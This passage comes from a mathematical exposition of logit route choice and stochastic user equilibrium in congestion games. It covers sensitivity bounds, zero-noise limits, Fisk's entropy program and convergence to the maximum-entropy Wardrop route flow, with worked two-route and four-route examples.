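They drop the squared mean and bound the remaining sum by 1. That sum is near 1 only if almost all the probability is on one option and v changes almost only that option's cost. But then the squared mean is also near 1, so the variance is near 0.

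Numbers between a and b have a variance of at most (b − a)²/4, which gives a better bound. If a and b are the smallest and largest entries of v, then (b − a)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2, so the variance is at most 1/2. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, shows that the variance reaches this maximum when the player picks each of two options half the time and v raises the cost of one by as much as it lowers the cost of the other. With more than two options, logit probabilities can only approach this case. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) shows that they do so when two options tie and all the others become far worse.

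Wang calls the Euclidean constant classical. *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster* (2017) uses an inequality from Böhning's earlier work on logistic regression that already implies this constant. Nair's contribution is to prove the constant for all ℓp norms and to show that no smaller constant works. These norms have the form (Σ |vᵢ|^q)^(1/q), where q ranges from 1 (the sum of absolute changes) to infinity (the largest single change).

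The proof first takes ε = 1. For q = 1, the norm of the Jacobian is the largest column sum of absolute entries. Column i has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal, and the absolute values of its other entries add up to the same amount, so the total is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its largest row sum, which is the norm for q = ∞, has the same value. For every q in between, an interpolation inequality bounds the norm by a weighted geometric mean of these two norms, so it is also at most 1/2. Dividing by ε gives the bound 1/(2ε) for general ε.

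In one of Nair's examples, two of ten options tie and the other eight are worse by 20ε; the measured ratio is 0.49999995 at ε = 1. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with two actions and ε = 0.25, the largest ratio was 1.9996, just below the bound of 2. Nair also rejects a constant of 1/4 from earlier work as too small. A single probability changes with its own cost at a rate of at most 1/(4ε), but the other probabilities change at the same time.

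The halved constant applies only if the same norm measures costs and probabilities. Akbaş and colleagues measure costs by the largest change and probabilities by the sum of absolute changes, and obtain the constant 1/ε. If two routes are tied, raising the cost of one by a small amount h and lowering the cost of the other by h shifts a probability of about h/(2ε) from the first to the second. The absolute changes in probability then sum to about h/ε, so the constant 1/ε cannot be halved.

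Akbaş and colleagues also give a version of the bound that is unaffected by equal changes in all costs. The sum of absolute changes in the probabilities is at most s/(2ε), where s is the largest cost change minus the smallest. This sum counts every switch twice, so the net share of drivers who move is at most s/(4ε). With ε at 2 minutes, a one-minute delay on one route can therefore divert at most 12.5% of drivers, however many routes there are. The delay on the 10-minute route in the example diverts 12.4%, close to this limit.

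### From traffic to choices

In a congestion game the costs depend on the traffic. For a nonatomic game with route shares x, let C(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the route costs with respect to the shares, and let F(x) be the logit response to the costs at x. By the chain rule,

DF(x) = −(1/ε)(diag(p) − pp′) C(x).

Wang uses the corresponding formula for payoffs that are linear in the shares. Route costs are sums of link costs, and link flows are sums of route flows, so if every link cost is k times continuously differentiable, F is too. In the two-route game from the introduction, the cost of A minus the cost of B is 3x − 1, so the response has slope −3p(1 − p)/ε, where p is the probability of A. At x = 1/3 and ε = 0.1, this slope is −7.5. Raising A's share of traffic by 1 percentage point therefore lowers the share that would choose A by about 7.5 percentage points.

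Exact best responses have no comparable bound. Akbaş and colleagues cite a theorem by Cui and Koeppl about large-population games with finitely many actions and a finite horizon. By this theorem, if we select a single best response to each population state, the resulting map from states to states is either constant or not even Lipschitz.

Kinks in the link costs cause kinks in the response. Suppose that route A costs 4/3 until it carries a third of the traffic, and 1 + x after that. At ε = 0.1, the response then has slope −5 just below x = 1/3 and −7.5 just above. It is still continuous, so Brouwer's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium, and it is Lipschitz if the costs are. But it has no single derivative at the kink, so a linear prediction there needs different slopes for a rise and a fall in traffic, and Newton's method loses its usual guarantee of fast convergence. A cost that jumps,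 such as a toll that starts at a threshold, generally makes the response jump too, because the noise smooths the choice between routes and not the costs. A kink or jump on a link that every route uses does not cause one in the response, since it changes all the route costs equally.

In an atomic game, kinks in the cost functions don't affect the response, because the players can produce only finitely many loads on a link and only the costs at those loads matter. Each player's expected cost on a route is a polynomial in the other players' choice probabilities, so the player's logit response is infinitely differentiable in those probabilities.

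### Steeper slopes as the noise shrinks

At a tie between two routes, the slope of the choice probability with respect to one route's cost has magnitude 1/(4ε), which is 0.25 at ε = 1, 2.5 at ε = 0.1 and 25 at ε = 0.01. The slope is bounded for each positive ε, but no single bound holds for all of them. Any smooth rule that closely approximates exact minimization also has steep slopes, because a route's probability must fall from near 1 to near 0 over a narrow range of costs. The largest derivative with respect to ε also grows as ε shrinks. It equals 0.22/ε and occurs where the two costs differ by about 1.5ε.

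A linear prediction works for a smaller range of cost changes when the response is steeper. Suppose that two routes have equal costs and ε = 0.1. If the cost of one rises by 0.1, the derivative predicts that its probability will fall by 25 percentage points, and the actual fall is 23. If the cost rises by 0.5, the predicted fall is 125 points, which is impossible because the probability starts at 50 percent, and the actual fall is 49.

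Whitehouse and colleagues face this trade-off when they choose ε for their medical estimates. A small ε keeps the softmax-weighted mean close to the true maximum, but their bound on the second-order error is proportional to the squared error in the estimated outcomes divided by ε. They reduce ε as the sample grows, but slowly enough that the second-order error stays small as the estimates improve.

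Since the expected excess cost for two routes is at most 0.28ε, an analyst who accepts an excess of up to δ can set ε = δ/0.28. The slope of the choice probabilities at a tie is then about 0.07/δ, so halving δ doubles the slope.

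## What remains when the noise vanishes and costs are fixed

If the costs stay fixed as the noise parameter ε shrinks to zero, every choice probability converges. A single cheapest option receives all the probability in the limit, and options that tie for cheapest share it equally. If the costs instead move toward a tie as ε shrinks, the limit can be any mixture of the tied options, because the response to costs at a tie becomes steeper.

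### A single cheapest option

Let m be the lowest cost and gᵢ = cᵢ − m the gap between option i and the cheapest. Since Z is at least exp(−m/ε),

P(i) = exp(−cᵢ/ε)/Z ≤ exp(−cᵢ/ε)/exp(−m/ε) = exp(−gᵢ/ε).

If one option is strictly cheapest, every other option has a positive gap, so its probability goes to zero exponentially fast. With two options whose costs differ by 1, the figures are:

| ε | Probability of the dearer option | Bound exp(−1/ε) |
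|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.135 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

In the example with routes of 10, 11 and 14 minutes, cutting ε from 2 minutes to half a minute raises the fastest route's share from 57% to 88%. The slowest route's share falls from 8% to 0.03%.

The bound applies to each option separately, so a large number of poor options can together hold most of the probability. Suppose that one route out of a million is a minute faster than all the others. At ε = 0.1 minutes, each slower route gets about one choice in a million, but together they get 98%. The fastest route's share reaches one half only when ε falls to 0.072, and it is 99.8% at ε = 0.05.

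Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, studies this case as part of the wider problem of linear programs smoothed by an entropy penalty. When one of n options costs g less than each of the others, the expected excess cost stays close to g until ε falls to about g/ln n. Once ε is below g/(1 + ln n), the excess is at most n·g·exp(1 − g/ε) and at least a ninth of that bound. Cominetti and San Martín had already proved exponential convergence for linear programs in 1994, but their proof gives no usable estimate of the rate.

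Weed calls the smallest gap "quite brittle", because a single nearly optimal alternative can make it tiny. If we add a route of 10.01 minutes to the three-route example, ε must fall well below 0.01 minutes before the fastest route dominates, even though the new route is less than a second slower. Weed therefore chooses a tolerance τ and accepts every solution within τ of the best. The next gap then sets the rate of convergence, and the bound on the excess cost rises by τ.

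### Exact ties

Suppose that k of the n options tie for cheapest. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the logit formula by exp(m/ε) gives

P(i) = exp(−gᵢ/ε) / (k + Σ exp(−gⱼ/ε)),

where the sum runs over the dearer options. Every term in the sum goes to zero with ε, so the denominator goes to k. The numerator is 1 for each of the cheapest options and goes to zero for the others. In the limit, each of the cheapest options therefore has probability 1/k. Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, prove this limit for games with several populations, each of which divides evenly among its own best options.

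The split is even because all mixtures of the cheapest options have the same expected cost, so only the entropy penalty distinguishes them, however small its weight. A different penalty or correlated random errors can select another mixture. In the example of the car and the two identical buses, a traveller who makes the same error about both buses takes the car half the time at every noise level, but under logit the car's share stays at a third even in the zero-noise limit.

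In the two-route game from the introduction, the routes have equal costs when a share x = 1/3 of the traffic is on route A. As ε goes to zero, the share that the logit response sends to A converges to 1 for x below 1/3, to 1/2 at x = 1/3, and to 0 for x above 1/3. This limiting rule has no fixed point, because it maps 1/3 to 1/2, smaller shares to 1, and larger shares to 0. The Wardrop equilibrium x = 1/3 is therefore not a fixed point when the limit is taken separately at each x, and the same is true when a tie sends every driver to the same route.

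### Near-ties that shrink with the noise

Now let the gap between two options depend on ε. If the gap equals kε for a fixed number k, the dearer option has probability

1/(1 + exp(kε/ε)) = 1/(1 + eᵏ)

for every ε. The costs become equal in the limit, but the split does not change. Every split strictly between 0 and 1 arises in this way from some k, with negative values for the cases in which the other option is dearer. For example, k = ln 2 keeps a third of the choices on the dearer option. In the two-route game, that means a share x = 1/3 + (ε ln 2)/3 on A, which is 0.356 at ε = 0.1 and 0.336 at ε = 0.01. The response is 1/3 in both cases.

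If the cost gap shrinks more slowly than ε, for example as √ε, the cheaper option takes all the traffic in the limit. A toll operator can therefore attract nearly all the traffic by slightly undercutting an equally good rival. At ε = 0.01, a toll 0.1 lower than the rival's attracts 99.995% of the traffic. If the gap shrinks faster than ε, the split becomes even.

The probability of the dearer option depends only on the ratio of the gap to ε:

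| Gap | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.0045% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The order of the two limits therefore matters. If ε goes to zero first while the gap is positive, the probability goes to zero and stays there as the gap closes. If the gap closes first, the probability goes to one half and stays there as ε goes to zero.

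As ε goes to zero, the probability of choosing the costlier of two options converges pointwise in the cost gap, but not uniformly. For any fixed gap the probability goes to zero, but no single ε makes it small for all gaps. A gap equal to ε leaves 26.9% of choices on the costlier option, and this share approaches half as the gap shrinks to zero. Convergence is uniform only over gaps that stay above some positive number g, where the probability is at most exp(−g/ε). Other continuous rules, such as probit, also fail to converge uniformly, because a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous and exact minimization jumps at a tie.

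Expected costs converge uniformly as the noise level ε goes to zero. With two options, the expected cost exceeds the minimum by at most 0.28ε, whatever the gap between their costs, because mistakes are common only when the gap is small, and then they add little. *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (2021) uses a similar fact about whole populations. It measures a population's distance from equilibrium by the total payoff players would gain by switching to best responses to the current state. Adding a penalty with values between 0 and 1 and weight ε changes this measure by at most ε in every state.

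Near-ties also matter less when the gap varies from person to person. Whitehouse and colleagues bound the expected excess cost by the sum of gᵢ exp(−gᵢ/ε) over the options. Each term peaks at about 0.37ε, when the gap equals ε. But if the gaps have a bounded density near zero, the share of people with gaps that small is proportional to ε, and each of them loses an amount proportional to ε, so the average loss is proportional to ε². For two routes whose cost difference follows a standard normal distribution, the average loss at ε = 0.1 is about 0.006, compared with a worst case of 0.028 for a single person.

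Averaging over random payoffs can also smooth the limiting choices. In *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026), payoffs contain a normally distributed disturbance, so exact ties have probability zero. Without a tie, the logit probability of the best option converges to 1 as the logit noise vanishes. Since probabilities never exceed 1, the dominated convergence theorem implies that the average choice probabilities also converge, and each option's limit is the probability that it is best. For example, if route A costs 0.5 more than route B on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 1, A's limiting share is 31%. This share changes gradually with the average costs, although each person's choice still switches abruptly.

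### Limits of logit choices and the best-response graph

When options tie for the lowest cost, the limit of logit choices is a set rather than a single choice. As the noise vanishes and the costs converge, every limit of logit choices is a best response to the limiting costs, and every best response, including every mixture of tied options, is the limit of some sequence of logit choices.

For the first half, suppose that the costs converge to c, the noise level ε goes to zero, and the logit probabilities converge to p. If option i is not among the cheapest at c, its cost there exceeds the minimum by some g > 0. Under the approaching costs, this gap eventually exceeds g/2, so the probability of i is at most exp(−g/(2ε)), which goes to zero. The limit p therefore puts weight only on the cheapest options at c, so it is a best response.

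For the second half, take any mixture p of the options that are cheapest at c, and adjust their costs as ε shrinks:

- if pᵢ is positive, set the cost of i to m − ε ln pᵢ;
- if pᵢ is zero, set it to m + √ε.

The costs of the other options stay unchanged. The adjusted costs converge to c as ε → 0. After multiplication by exp(m/ε), the terms in Z for options with positive pᵢ equal pᵢ and sum to 1, while the other terms tend to 0. The logit probabilities therefore converge to p.

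Together, these two halves mean that the graphs of the logit rule converge to the graph of the best-response correspondence. Each graph is a set of pairs, and each pair consists of a list of costs and a response to it. The graphs converge in the Painlevé–Kuratowski sense, which means that every point of the limit set can be approached by points of the sets in the sequence, and that these sets do not accumulate anywhere else. In the two-route game with ε = 0.01, the plot of the response against x drops from 99% to 1% between x = 0.318 and x = 0.349. As ε shrinks further, this steep stretch approaches the whole vertical segment at x = 1/3, including the point one third of the way up, where the Wardrop equilibrium lies.

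A theorem that Hédy Attouch proved in 1977, stated in *A slope generalization of Attouch theorem* (Daniilidis, Salas and Tapia-García, 2023), gives another proof. It states that the regions above a sequence of convex functions converge exactly when the graphs of their subdifferentials converge and a further condition holds, which keeps an additive constant from drifting. The subdifferential at a point is the set of slopes of all the planes that touch the function there from below. It contains only the gradient at a smooth point and a range of slopes at a kink.

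The negative of the soft minimum is a convex function of the costs, and its gradient is the negative of the vector of choice probabilities. The negative of the true minimum is also convex, but it has kinks where options tie for cheapest, and its subgradients there are the negatives of the mixtures of cheapest options. The two functions differ by at most ε ln n, so the regions above their graphs converge as ε goes to zero, and by the theorem the graphs of the responses converge too. The same argument works for any bounded, strictly convex penalty, so graph convergence is much less specific to logit than the even split at exact ties.

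Solan and Solan (2019), in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*, make the convergence quantitative. They add each option's probability to its payoff, which is the negative of its cost, to get yᵢ = P(i) − cᵢ. Any list of these numbers comes from exactly one combination of costs and logit probabilities. It also comes from exactly one combination of costs and an exact best response, which goes back to Kohlberg and Mertens (1986). Solan and Solan pair the two combinations that give the same list.

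Suppose two routes both cost 0 and the best response puts a third of the traffic on the first. At ε = 0.01, the matching logit point has costs of 0.0034 and −0.0034 and puts 33.7% on the first route. In general, with n options, each cost and probability at the logit point is within nδ of its value at the matching best-response point, where δ is any number that exceeds 1/(1 + exp(δ/ε)). For instance, δ can be about 0.16 at ε = 0.1, 0.034 at ε = 0.01 and 0.0053 at ε = 0.001. So the approximation is uniform if we allow small changes in the costs as well as in the choices. Solan and Solan use this to approximate the graph of Nash equilibria by that of logit equilibria.

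A response can have a low expected excess cost without being near this graph. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show this with an example that can be restated in terms of roads. A driver chooses between two roads and a bypass, while another driver takes one of the two roads at random. Sharing a road costs 1, having it alone costs 0, and the bypass always costs 0.51. Whatever the other driver's probabilities, one of the roads has an expected cost of at most 0.5, so the bypass is never a best response. But if the other driver is equally likely to take either road, the bypass costs only 0.01 more than the best option. The logit rule then gives the bypass a probability of 31% at ε = 0.1, which falls to a negligible 0.002% at ε = 0.001.

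Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also prove that the discrepancy disappears in the limit. For any distance δ > 0, there is a positive tolerance such that, whatever the other players do, every response whose excess cost is within the tolerance lies within δ of the best-response graph. Logit's excess cost is at most ε ln n, so all logit responses in a given game lie within δ of the graph once ε is small enough. In the example, the tolerance has to be small compared with the 0.01 gap between the bypass and the best road.

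In a game, every limit of logit responses is still a best response, provided that costs vary continuously with traffic. But for every mixture of tied routes to be such a limit, changes in traffic must be able to shift the tied costs in every direction. For example, if two roads have the same constant cost, the logit response is an even split for every traffic pattern and every ε, so the even split is the only limit, although any split is a best response.

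Shared links can have a similar effect. Suppose a trip has two stages, each with a northern and a southern road. The cost of a route is the sum of its two road costs, so the logit rule makes the choices in the two stages independent. If all four roads cost the same, sending half the drivers north twice and the other half south twice is a best response. No sequence of logit choices converges to this split, because each driver's first choice determines the second.

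### Extending the response to zero noise

The logit formula is undefined at ε = 0, but the response may still extend smoothly to that point if we define it there as the best response. Away from ties it does. Suppose that option 1 is strictly cheapest. Every other option has probability

exp(−gᵢ/ε) / (1 + Σ exp(−gⱼ/ε)),

where the sum runs over all options except 1. Any derivative of exp(−g/ε) with respect to g and ε, of any order, is exp(−g/ε) times a polynomial in g and 1/ε. As ε goes to zero, the exponential shrinks faster than any power of 1/ε grows, so all these derivatives go to zero. They do so uniformly as long as the gaps stay above some positive number. Setting the probability to zero at ε = 0 therefore gives a function that is infinitely differentiable in the costs and the noise, including at ε = 0 itself, where all its derivatives are zero.

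The function exp(−1/ε) is the standard example of a function that is positive for every ε > 0 but whose Taylor coefficients at zero are all zero. When one option has a strictly lower cost than the others, the difference between the logit rule and exact minimization also has only zero coefficients when expanded in powers of ε.

In a game, the response generally cannot be a smoother function of traffic than the costs are. Cianfanelli and Como assume that payoffs have continuous first derivatives and show that, near a strict equilibrium, the response extends to zero noise as a continuously differentiable function. In a strict equilibrium, everyone in a population uses the same option and strictly prefers it to the others. Near such an equilibrium, the response's slopes with respect to traffic are zero at zero noise. Cianfanelli and Como use this result to follow logit equilibria as the noise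 goes to zero.

When costs and noise can vary together, the logit response has no continuous extension to ε = 0 at a tie. Along the path where the cost gap is kε, the response stays at 1/(1 + eᵏ) all the way to the tie, so different values of k give different limits at the same point. Assigning the value one half there matches only the path with k = 0. If the costs stay exactly tied and only ε varies, the response extends smoothly to ε = 0, because the cost gaps to the remaining routes are all positive.

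The slopes from the previous section show the same contrast: as ε goes to zero, pᵢpⱼ/ε vanishes away from ties but grows without bound at a tie between two cheapest options. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) derives a similar formula for games with any smooth, strictly convex penalty that is steep at the boundary. In that formula, the slopes of the response are the slopes of the payoffs multiplied by the inverse of the penalty's curvature and divided by ε. The curvature stays finite where the response keeps every probability away from zero, so the steepening near ties is not specific to logit.

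With two options, the logit response is 1/(1 + eᵏ), where k = gap/ε is the cost gap in units of the noise. This is a smooth function of k, so measuring the gap this way removes the discontinuity. When the costs tie in the limit, we need the limit of k as well as the limiting costs to know the limiting choices. In a game, traffic adjusts as ε falls, and the equilibrium condition determines k.

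## Equilibrium with many small players and its zero-noise limit

In a nonatomic game, a logit equilibrium is a traffic pattern in which the share of drivers on each route equals the share the logit rule gives at the costs that pattern produces. At least one exists for every positive ε, and there is only one when link costs rise with flow. As ε goes to zero, it approaches a Wardrop equilibrium. In the two-route game from the introduction, the share on route A therefore tends to 1/3, even though the logit rule would split drivers evenly if the two routes had fixed, equal costs.

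### Stochastic user equilibrium

In 1977, Daganzo and Sheffi formalized the idea as stochastic user equilibrium, an extension of Wardrop's criterion. Wardrop's criterion requires that no driver can shorten his trip by changing route. Daganzo and Sheffi require instead that no driver believes he can, given his errors in judging travel times.

For the logit version, let d_w be the demand of origin–destination pair w, meaning the amount of traffic between the two places, and let n_w be the number of routes open to it. Let h_r be the flow on route r, and c_r(h) the cost of that route when the route flows are h. In equilibrium,

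h_r = d_w · exp(−c_r(h)/ε) / Σ_s exp(−c_s(h)/ε)

for every route r of every pair w, where s runs over the routes of the same pair. The flows appear on both sides, so in general the equation has no closed-form solution.

Brouwer's theorem shows that a logit equilibrium exists if the link costs are continuous. Any division of the traffic among the routes determines the route costs, and if all drivers choose again by the logit rule at those costs, they produce another division of the same traffic. The map from the old division to the new one is continuous, and the possible divisions form a closed, bounded, convex set, so some division maps to itself. That division is a logit equilibrium. The argument works whether costs rise or fall with flow, and it does not need a potential.

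### Fisk's program

When the game has Beckmann's potential V, the equilibrium also solves a minimization problem, which Caroline Fisk found in 1980. Define the route entropy as

H(h) = −Σ_w Σ_r h_r ln(h_r/d_w),

where r runs over the routes of pair w. This is the entropy of each pair's route shares, weighted by the pair's demand and added up. Fisk's program is to minimize

V(h) − εH(h)

over all non-negative route flows that add up to the demand of each pair. Leurent (2005), in *Contributions to the logit assignment model*, writes the program in this form. Fisk's original has h_r ln h_r in place of h_r ln(h_r/d_w), but with fixed demand the two versions differ only by a constant.

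The derivative of V with respect to h_r is the cost c_r. With a multiplier μ_w for the demand of pair w, the first-order condition for each route is

c_r(h) + ε ln(h_r/d_w) + ε = μ_w.

The condition has the same form as the one for a single driver with an entropy penalty, except that V replaces his expected cost, and solving it gives the logit formula in the same way. Replacing V with the drivers' total cost would give a different answer, because the derivative of total cost also includes the delay that each driver causes to others.

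This derivation assumes that every route carries some flow. Qiao and Sun (2026), in *Conditional Stochastic User Equilibrium as a Gibbs Distribution*, justify this with the same argument as for a single driver. When a route is empty, moving a little flow onto it lowers the penalty −εH by more than it can raise V.

If no link cost falls as flow rises, V is convex. Since −H is strictly convex, Fisk's objective then has exactly one minimizer. Every logit equilibrium satisfies the objective's first-order conditions, and any point that satisfies them minimizes a convex function, so the logit equilibrium is unique.

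### Why Wardrop route flows need not be unique

The potential V depends on the route flows only through the link flows. If two patterns of route flow put the same traffic on every link, V has the same value for both, and if one is a Wardrop equilibrium, so is the other. *A Day-to-Day Dynamical Approach to the Most Likely User Equilibrium Problem* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole set of equilibria when link costs rise strictly with flow. The Wardrop link flows are then unique, and the Wardrop route flows are all the route flows that produce them. These route flows form a polyhedron, which is a single point if no two patterns of route flow give the same link flows. Real networks rarely meet this condition. The paper cites one network in which more than half a billion routes between a single origin and destination can carry traffic at equilibrium.

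The ambiguity affects questions about who is on the road, such as which neighbourhoods a bridge's traffic comes from or which groups of drivers would pay a toll, but not forecasts of how busy each road will be. Li and colleagues warn that an arbitrary choice among Wardrop route flows is hard to justify and can change disproportionately when the inputs change slightly.

For any ε > 0, however small, the entropy term determines the route flows uniquely, because V is constant and −εH is strictly convex along any direction that leaves the link flows unchanged.

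The logit equilibrium depends on which routes the modeller lists, because every listed route gets some traffic. In Beckmann's model, the modeller can list all routes without loops, since the slow ones stay empty. Leurent points out that Fisk left open which routes to list in the logit model.

### Equal costs after a correction

The first-order condition can also be written in terms of the route's share p_r = h_r/d_w. For all routes of a pair,

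c_r + ε ln p_r = M_w,

where M_w is the soft minimum of the pair's route costs. Gentile (2018), in *New formulations of the stochastic user equilibrium with logit route choice*, reads this as Wardrop's own principle applied to a corrected cost. Since ln p_r is negative, the correction is a discount, and less popular routes get larger discounts. In the two-route game at ε = 0.1, route A costs 1.353 and has 35.3% of the traffic, so its discount is 0.104. Route B costs 1.293 and has a discount of 0.044. Both corrected costs are 1.249.

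The corrected cost also explains why the logit equilibrium is unique. It is as if each route had an extra link of its own, with a cost of ε ln p_r that rises strictly with the route's flow. Different route flows that produce the same link flows therefore no longer give the same route costs. Gentile uses the correspondence to adapt algorithms for Wardrop equilibrium to the logit case and to lower ε smoothly to zero.

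For two routes r and s of the same pair, subtracting one condition from the other gives

c_r − c_s = ε ln(p_s/p_r).

Unless the two routes carry equal flows, their costs differ at every positive ε, and the busier route is the cheaper one.

### Convergence to Wardrop equilibrium

Let h^ε be the logit equilibrium at noise level ε and h* any Wardrop equilibrium, and suppose again that link costs never fall with flow, so that h* minimizes V. Because h^ε minimizes Fisk's objective,

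V(h^ε) − εH(h^ε) ≤ V(h*) − εH(h*).

For each pair, entropy per unit of demand lies between zero and ln n_w. Rearranging therefore gives

0 ≤ V(h^ε) − V(h*) ≤ ε[H(h^ε) − H(h*)] ≤ ε Σ_w d_w ln n_w.

Qiao and Sun prove the outer bound. For a single pair with one unit of demand, it equals ε ln n, which is also the looser bound on a logit chooser's expected excess cost when costs are fixed.

The possible route flows form a closed and bounded set, so the equilibria h^ε have at least one limit point as ε goes to zero. Since V is continuous and V(h^ε) approaches the minimum of V, every limit point minimizes V and is therefore a Wardrop equilibrium. If link costs rise strictly with flow, all Wardrop equilibria have the same link flows, so the link flows of h^ε converge to them. *DiLLSUE* (2026), which presents a solver for a model where drivers choose link by link, states the same limit for that model.

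The outer bound is often too loose to be useful at realistic noise levels. In a test on the western part of the Paris region, Leurent sets the precision so that about three in four drivers choose a route that is five minutes faster than the alternative, which corresponds to an ε of 4.3 minutes. If each pair had a thousand routes, the bound on the excess potential would be about 30 minutes per driver, on trips that typically take an hour.

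If h* is the Wardrop equilibrium to which h^ε converges, the entropy difference in the middle expression, ε[H(h^ε) − H(h*)], goes to zero, so the excess potential shrinks faster than ε.

The excess potential also limits the error in the link flows. If the cost of every link rises by at least m per unit of flow, the excess is at least m/2 times the sum of the squared errors. The outer bound then implies that the errors are at most proportional to √ε. The middle expression improves this rate to ε when every route carries traffic in the limit. Near that limit, the gain in entropy is at most proportional to the error in the link flows, so the squared error is at most proportional to ε times the error.

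### Solving the two-route game

In the two-route game, the cost of A minus the cost of B is 3x − 1, where x is the share on A. The equilibrium condition is therefore

3x − 1 = ε ln((1 − x)/x).

As x goes from 0 to 1, the left side rises and the right side falls from plus infinity to minus infinity, so they cross once. Solving numerically gives:

| ε | Share on A | Cost of A minus cost of B | Cost difference divided by ε | Excess potential | Bound ε ln 2 |
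|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.014 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.353 | 0.060 | 0.604 | 0.0006 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.0068 | 0.683 | 0.000008 | 0.0069 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 0 | ln 2 = 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

When x is near 1/3, (1 − x)/x is near 2, so the right side of the equation is about ε ln 2. Hence

x ≈ 1/3 + (ε ln 2)/3.

This is the near-tie from the previous section at which the logit response is exactly 1/3.

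If the costs are fixed and equal, the logit rule sends half of the drivers to each route however small ε is. In the game, the costs become equal only in the limit. If half of the drivers took A when ε = 0.01, route A would cost 1.5 and route B would cost 1. The difference would be 50 times ε, so almost everyone would choose B. As drivers leave A, the difference shrinks, and the flow settles when A costs just enough more than B to keep two thirds of the drivers on B. Under the logit rule, that difference is about ε ln 2. It vanishes as ε goes to zero, but the split depends on the ratio of the difference to ε, which tends to ln 2.

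Congestion therefore determines the shares, and the small cost difference adjusts to the value that produces them. The same holds with more routes. If routes r and s both carry traffic in the limit, their cost difference divided by ε tends to the logarithm of the ratio of their limiting shares. When costs do not depend on traffic, no such difference can arise, and traffic again splits evenly.

When costs are fixed, more noise raises the average cost unless all the costs are equal. In this game, more noise lowers the average cost, from 1.333 in the zero-noise limit to 1.314 at ε = 0.1 and 1.265 at ε = 1. The Wardrop equilibrium puts more traffic on B than the even split that minimizes total cost, and noise moves some of that traffic to A.

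The error is not always proportional to ε. If an unused route costs more than the used ones at the Wardrop equilibrium, its logit share goes to zero exponentially fast. Convergence is slower if an unused route costs the same as the used ones. Suppose that A costs 1 + x, where x is the share of drivers on A, and B always costs 1. At the Wardrop equilibrium nobody takes A, and both routes cost 1. The logit share on A is 0.163 at ε = 0.1, 0.034 at ε = 0.01 and 0.0052 at ε = 0.001. The error here is of order ε ln(1/ε), because A's share goes to zero only if the cost difference between the routes, divided by ε, grows without bound.

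### Which route flows survive

Now extend the two-route game with a second stage. After A or B, every driver takes one of two identical roads, C or D, each of which has a cost equal to its own flow. There are four routes: AC, AD, BC and BD. In a Wardrop equilibrium, A carries 1/3 of the traffic, B carries 2/3, and C and D carry half each. If t is the flow on AC, the other route flows follow:

AC = t, AD = 1/3 − t, BC = 1/2 − t, BD = 1/6 + t.

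Every t from 0 to 1/3 gives a Wardrop equilibrium, so the Wardrop route flows form a line segment. Everyone who takes A continues on D at t = 0 and on C at t = 1/3.

The logit equilibrium converges to one point of this segment as ε goes to zero. C and D are identical, so at every ε they carry equal flows and have equal costs. The drivers on A therefore split evenly between C and D, and so do the drivers on B. If x is again the share on A, the four flows are x/2, x/2, (1 − x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. At ε = 0.1 they are 0.177, 0.177, 0.323 and 0.323, and as ε goes to zero they tend to (1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3), the point with t = 1/6.

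This is the Wardrop route flow with the highest entropy. The entropy is 1.33 at t = 1/6 and falls to 1.01 at both ends of the segment. In general, the logit equilibrium h^ε converges to the maximum-entropy Wardrop route flow as ε → 0 whenever link costs never fall as flow rises. The proof uses the inequality V(h^ε) − V(h*) ≤ ε[H(h^ε) − H(h*)], where h* is any Wardrop equilibrium. The left side is never negative, so h^ε has at least as much entropy as h*. By continuity, so does every limit point of h^ε. These limit points are themselves Wardrop equilibria, so each has the highest entropy in that set. Because the set is convex and entropy is strictly concave, only one route flow has the highest entropy, and h^ε converges to it. Li and colleagues call the result well known and trace it to work by Larsson and others in 2001 and by Mamun and others in 2011.

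Transport researchers also call this route flow the most likely one, because more arrangements of individual drivers produce it than produce any other route flow with the same link flows. With twelve drivers in the example, the maximum-entropy flow has two drivers on AC, two on AD, four on BC and four on BD. There are 207,900 ways to assign the drivers to routes in these numbers. At t = 0 the numbers are 0, 4, 6 and 2, which gives 13,860 ways, one fifteenth as many. Calling the maximum-entropy flow the most likely one assumes that we know only the link flows and treat every arrangement as equally probable.

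*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, connects the two problems in another way. It maximizes entropy with only the average travel cost fixed, rather than requiring all travellers to take shortest paths. The solution is the logit formula, with the precision θ as the Lagrange multiplier of the cost constraint. As θ grows, the average cost approaches its Wardrop value and the path flows approach the most likely ones.

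In the four-route example, drivers in the maximum-entropy flow divide between C and D in the same proportions whether they came by A or by B. This property is called proportionality. The logit equilibrium has it at every ε, because the logit rule makes the choices in the two stages independent. Li and colleagues cite a study of a large set of taxi trajectories in which proportionality held approximately. That is evidence for proportionality, but not for the logit rule in particular. In large networks, proportionality between pairs of alternative road segments is not enough to determine the maximum-entropy flow, which must also satisfy conditions on larger combinations of routes.

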